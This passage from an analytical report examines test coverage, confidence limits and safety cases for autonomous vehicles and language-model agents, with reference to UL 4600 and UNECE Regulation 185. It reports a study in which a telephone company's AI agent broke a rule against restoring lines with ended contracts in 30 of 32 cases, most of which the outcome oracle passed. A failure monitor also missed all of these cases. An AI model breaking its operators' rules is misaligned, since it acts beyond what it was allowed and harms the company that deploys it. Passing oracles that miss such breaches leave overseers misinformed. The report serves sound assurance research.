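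The evidence that the agent meets or fails the first requirement is weak. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would succeed in 57.6 percent or fewer of its missions in about one in four sets of 250 trials. At 95 percent confidence, a success rate of 60.8 percent in 500 random trials shows only that the true rate is above about 57 percent. Showing that the true rate exceeds 60 percent would take about 10,000 trials with the same observed success rate.

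The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps in every mission, but the tests report an average. If the agent spent 60 steps in unsafe zones in one mission out of five and 4.4 in the others, the average would be 15.5, but a fifth of missions would break the requirement. Testers could correct this by reporting the share of missions that exceed 20 steps.

A model checker calculated the last column from a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle. As printed, the formula for reaching the goal uses the code for a collision, so it requires a crash in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results suggest that the calculation used the right codes. Errors like this are easier to find when a safety case puts each requirement next to its evidence.

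### UL 4600 and the UN driving regulation

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it centres on a safety case that makes a "compelling, comprehensive and valid claim" of safety for a particular application and environment. The scope clauses in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600* describe the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case. The standard lists topics to consider, and developers have to add whatever else is relevant to their product, so covering every listed topic doesn't complete the case. The scope also includes foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to sensors.

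The third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, it also added requirements for behaviour after an incident, when the Cruise car did much of its harm, and defined one kind of safety performance indicator more precisely. Developers use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold in service.

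Outsiders may never see a developer's safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that developers need not publish any technical information from it, and that an assessment report gives the degree of conformity to the standard but not the contents of the safety case. A reader of the report therefore can't check which categories the developer used or how many tests covered each one.

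The United Nations has chosen a similar approach for driverless vehicles. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet in force as a UN regulation. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that they have six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027.

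UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, and that their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a parallel global technical regulation that requires a safety case for the entire driving task, along with virtual, track and road tests and monitoring after release. In a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explains that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

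Regulation may require some developers to show test coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the regulation as requiring proof that tests cover the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the vehicle, with documented methods, metrics and targets. Foretellix sells testing software for automated vehicles, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation. Even if the interpretation is correct, the manufacturer has to connect the coverage target to a level of risk.

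### Fifty categories and the 0.1 percent outside them

Suppose a developer's catalogue has fifty equally common categories that together account for 99.9 percent of operation. The policy passes 1,000 representative tests in each category, 50,000 in total. Coverage of the catalogue is 100 percent, and the developer wants to state an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

One approach is to limit each category's failure rate separately. For all fifty limits to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the developer can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally, giving 0.1 percent to each category. The limit for a category is then

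1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.69 percent.

Nobody has tested the 0.1 percent of operation outside the catalogue, so the cautious assumption is that every episode there fails. The total is

0.999 × 0.69 percent + 0.1 percent ≈ 0.79 percent.

(If the developer commits beforehand to making the claim only when all fifty categories pass every test, there is no need to divide the 5 percent. The cell-by-cell bound described earlier then gives about 0.4 percent.)

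The developer can also pool the tests, because they are proportional to use within the catalogue. The 50,000 passes limit the failure rate there to about 0.006 percent, and the total becomes

0.999 × 0.006 percent + 0.1 percent ≈ 0.106 percent.

About 94 percent of this limit comes from situations outside the catalogue. Running ten times as many tests would lower the limit only to 0.1006 percent. Extending the catalogue to cover 99.99 percent of operation would lower it to 0.016 percent, with the same 50,000 tests spread in proportion to use.

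The pooled limit is much tighter, but it depends on the categories being equally common. If one category makes up 20 percent of operation instead of 2, the pooled limit rises to about 0.16 percent, because that category has too few tests for its share. The separate limit remains 0.79 percent no matter how operation is divided among the fifty categories, since each has the same limit of 0.69 percent. A developer who doesn't trust the exposure data therefore has a reason to report the separate limit, even though it is larger.

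If the developer could draw episodes at random from real operation, about 2,800 passes would support the same limit of 0.106 percent without any catalogue. The sample would include unlisted situations in proportion to how often they occur. However, engineers can run the 50,000 catalogue tests in simulation without endangering anybody, and can see which category a failure belongs to.

### What the argument takes for granted

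The calculation needs six premises. The table gives evidence that could support each one and a finding that would defeat it.

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Defeating finding |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue holds 99.9% of operation | About 3,000 new situations from real use, recorded after the catalogue was final, all fit it | Ten of those situations fit no category |
| The exposure weights are right | Counts from the places, seasons and hours of intended use | One category is far more common on the actual routes |
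| The tests represent each category | Testers draw speeds, gaps and other settings from their recorded distributions | Some settings occur in use but could never occur in a test |
| The oracle catches unsafe behaviour | Independent reviewers find no danger in a large random sample of passed tests | A passed test contains a dangerous manoeuvre |
| The simulator is faithful | The same tests give matching results on a track, including near the point of failure | The vehicle fails on the track where the simulation passes |
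| The tested policy is the deployed one | The network's parameters, software and sensors are identical in both | Developers retrained the policy after the tests |

Some of these findings change the limit by an amount the developer can calculate. If the catalogue covers only 99 percent of operation, the pooled limit rises to about 1 percent. If a tenth of one category's real situations, such as those with the smallest gaps between cars, could never occur in its tests, 0.2 percent of operation is untested, which alone is almost twice the original pooled limit.

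The 3,000 new situations support the catalogue's completeness at 95 percent confidence, and the 50,000 tests support the failure rate within it at 95 percent. Because the two 5 percent error rates can add up, the developer can claim only 90 percent confidence in both together. Using 97.5 percent for each restores 95 percent overall. This requires about 3,700 new situations and barely changes the pooled limit, which becomes 0.107 percent.

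A poor oracle can make the calculation meaningless. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows this with a simple inequality. Every unsafe episode is either one that the oracle fails or one that it passes, so

P(unsafe) ≤ P(oracle fails the episode) + P(unsafe, but oracle passes it).

Testing with the oracle puts a limit on only the first term. More of the same tests cannot reveal the second term, which has to be measured another way, for example by reviewing a random sample of passes. If 300 randomly chosen passes contain no unsafe episode, the second term is below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This 1 percent limit is about nine times the pooled limit of 0.106 percent, so 300 reviews would be too few for this case.

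Among 456 recorded conversations between a telephone company's AI agent and simulated customers, Huang found many that passed the benchmark even though the agent broke a rule. One company rule forbids the agent from restoring a line after seeing that the line's contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 conversations, and the agent broke the rule in 30. The benchmark's oracle, which checks the final outcome, passed 22 of those 30.

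Simulator errors are harder to quantify, because a wrong tyre model can affect every category at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that the realism of the model limits what simulations can show, while scenario coverage, exposure and duration limit physical tests. Track tests can check the simulator at selected points, but not across all 50,000 runs. The survey also warns against assuming that evidence still holds after a material change to the system. Replacing a camera can therefore invalidate the safety case even if the network's parameters stay the same.

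### Do coverage figures give false assurance?

Critics of safety cases argue that they create a false sense of security, because an adequate case is very difficult to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. A coverage figure makes the problem worse because "100 percent" suggests that the work is finished, and a busy reviewer can check that all fifty categories have results much more easily than they can check whether fifty is the right number.

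The main reply is that readers can find the gaps in an explicit argument. They can see from the fifty-category calculation that the unlisted 0.1 percent accounts for most of the pooled limit and that more catalogue tests won't help. They couldn't learn either fact from a bare statement of 100 percent coverage.

A case can also combine coverage with other evidence that addresses its weak points:

- **Proofs:** Where engineers can prove that no failure is reachable from any start in a category, that category's failure rate is zero under the proof's assumptions. This is especially useful for rare categories with severe consequences.
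- **Random tests from real use:** These can include situations that nobody thought to list.
- **Monitoring:** A vehicle that recognises nine out of ten unlisted situations and stops safely would reduce the pooled limit from 0.106 to 0.016 percent. The developer would need separate evidence for the "nine out of ten" and for the safety of stopping.

Monitoring after release can also show that a premise has become false, for example when traffic on a route changes. It cannot justify the original release, because it produces evidence only afterwards.

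The reply is convincing only if somebody who can see the case's premises is prepared to reject the case. In the AMLAS-RL example, a separate team looked for a weakness, found one and sent the policy back. If the developer chooses the categories, writes the oracle and reviews the result, and the public sees only a certificate, the gaps may be documented without anyone having acted on them. The critics' argument is therefore stronger than the reply when developers publish coverage figures without the rest of the case.

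### Evidence that fails together

Combining several kinds of evidence strengthens a safety case only to the extent that they can fail independently. Suppose a test suite and a proof each have a 5 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 percent. But if both rely on the same simulated physics, and a mistake in that physics accounts for 4 of each method's 5 percentage points, the chance that both miss the flaw is about 4 percent, sixteen times as high.

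The delivery vehicle's internal tests, random verification and probabilistic model all used the same simulator and the same random placement of objects. Their success rates of 60.2, 60.8 and 60.4 percent confirm that the measurement is repeatable, but a mistake in the simulated wheels would affect all three equally.

An engineer who doesn't think of flooded roads will probably leave them out of the catalogue, the simulator and the oracle. AMLAS-RL reduces this risk by using a separate verification team, although that team works from the same safety requirements as the development team. Huang had a second program written to check the agent's rules, and it gave the same result as the first on every rule in every conversation. The matching results mean the code is probably right, but they don't test the interpretation of the rules, which was the same in both programs.

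Two methods can also share their labels. Huang trained a monitor to predict failure from the early part of a conversation, using the benchmark oracle's verdicts as the correct answers. The monitor and the oracle both flagged 161 conversations, while 93 would be expected if they were independent. This overlap doesn't make the oracle more trustworthy, because the monitor was trained on its verdicts. The monitor flagged none of the 30 conversations in which the agent wrongly restored a line.

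When tests are repeated, the results within a single kind of evidence are not independent. The 456 conversations are four attempts at each of 114 tasks. One rule applied in all of them, and the agent never broke it. Treating the conversations as 456 independent tests gives an upper limit of 0.66 percent on the violation rate, while treating them as 114 gives 2.6 percent. Huang uses 2.6 percent because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again.

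Assessors who don't know how far their evidence overlaps can add the upper limits on the probability of separate kinds of failure instead of multiplying the chances of error. As in the calculation for the oracle, the sum is valid without assuming independence. It is often pessimistic, but multiplying without justification can make a safety case look many times stronger than it is.

### Coverage for language-model agents

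Researchers have begun to propose coverage measures for agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools. Lee and colleagues explain why older safety cases don't transfer easily to these agents. Those cases depend on a fixed specification and predictable behaviour, so that test coverage can show that the system does what its designers specified. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, and an outside supplier may make updates that the agent's owner can't control.

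*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) divides up the instructions in an agent's "skills", which are documents that each explain how to do a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. The paper uses a language model and human reviewers to turn each skill into rules of the form "when this condition arises, the agent shall do that". For example, one rule requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values. A run covers this rule if the agent adds such values. It passes if the agent uses formulas and fails if the agent calculates the values elsewhere. A run that loads the document but adds no calculated values does not cover the rule.

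Across five combinations of agent and model on the SkillsBench benchmark, the runs covered an average of only 39 to 46 percent of the rules. An agent could therefore complete its tasks while more than half of its instructions remained untested. Tan and colleagues also used the failed rules to improve the documents. They emphasised the instructions that agents had ignored, without adding new ones, and agents then succeeded in an average of 16 percent of the tasks that had failed before. The measure is therefore useful to developers, even though it does not provide a failure rate.

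The measure has two weaknesses as safety evidence. A language model decides which rules each run covers, and it agreed with human judges in 89 percent of sampled cases, so differences of a few points between agents may come from its mistakes. The measure also includes only the rules written in the document, which Tan and colleagues state are not a complete specification. If the document never tells the agent to protect private data, a run that leaks it can pass every rule.

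Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, measures five things instead: the share of available tools that the tests use, the share of possible decision paths, the range of states, the extreme values given to tools, and the share of intended language models tested. The tools are easy to count. The number of possible paths is unknown and may be infinite, so Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula from ecology:

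estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *d* is the number of different paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If tests have found 40 paths, with 20 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is 80 and coverage is 50 percent. If the next run finds a new path, the estimate rises to 85.1 and coverage falls to 48 percent. The suite has tested more than before, yet its score is lower.

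The states of such an agent include the text of its conversation, so their number has no fixed limit either. Bhardwaj groups the states and defines coverage as 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of groups seen and λ is the number testers expect for this type of agent. Seeing 50 groups gives 63 percent coverage if λ is 50 and 10 percent if it is 500. As with the bins on the Cart Pole grid, the score depends heavily on a number the testers choose.

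Other proposals divide different spaces. *RACC* (2026) uses directions in a language model's internal activity that researchers have linked to safety concepts. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) takes safety rules derived from an existing benchmark and generates new cases to measure how many unsafe patterns the rules miss. It treats absolute completeness as unattainable in practice.

*ASEval* (2026), a security-testing study, ran every risk test three times because the same test could lead to unsafe behaviour in one run and not in the next. Even three runs can miss a problem. If an agent misbehaves in 20 percent of runs of a particular test, it will behave safely in all three about half the time.

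Huang proposes recording coverage evidence in a ledger of requirements rather than as one percentage. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, and records what kind of result supports each entry. Passing every test in a suite establishes a requirement only for that suite, and a limit on risk requires a stated distribution of real use. A software gate that blocks every forbidden action can guarantee that a system with the gate obeys a rule, but not that the system would obey it without the gate.

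For the telephone agent, seven of the twenty rules were established on the recorded suite, and none had a limit for real use. Four methods together flagged 407 of the 456 conversations. Huang does not count the remaining 49 as safe, because each method checks for only one type of failure. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure counts are weak evidence about current agents. Huang treats any new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment that would need its own evidence.

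These proposals have no common space to partition. Four quantities, each with a known range, define every Cart Pole starting state, and a car maker can at least describe the roads and weather for which it built a vehicle. A language-model agent may receive almost any request, and a small difference in wording or in a tool's output can change what it does next. Testers can list its instructions, tools or paths, but full coverage of one list can leave most of another untested. Testers also lack agreed probabilities for the items on these lists, so they cannot yet weight the items by real use as the fifty-category calculation does.
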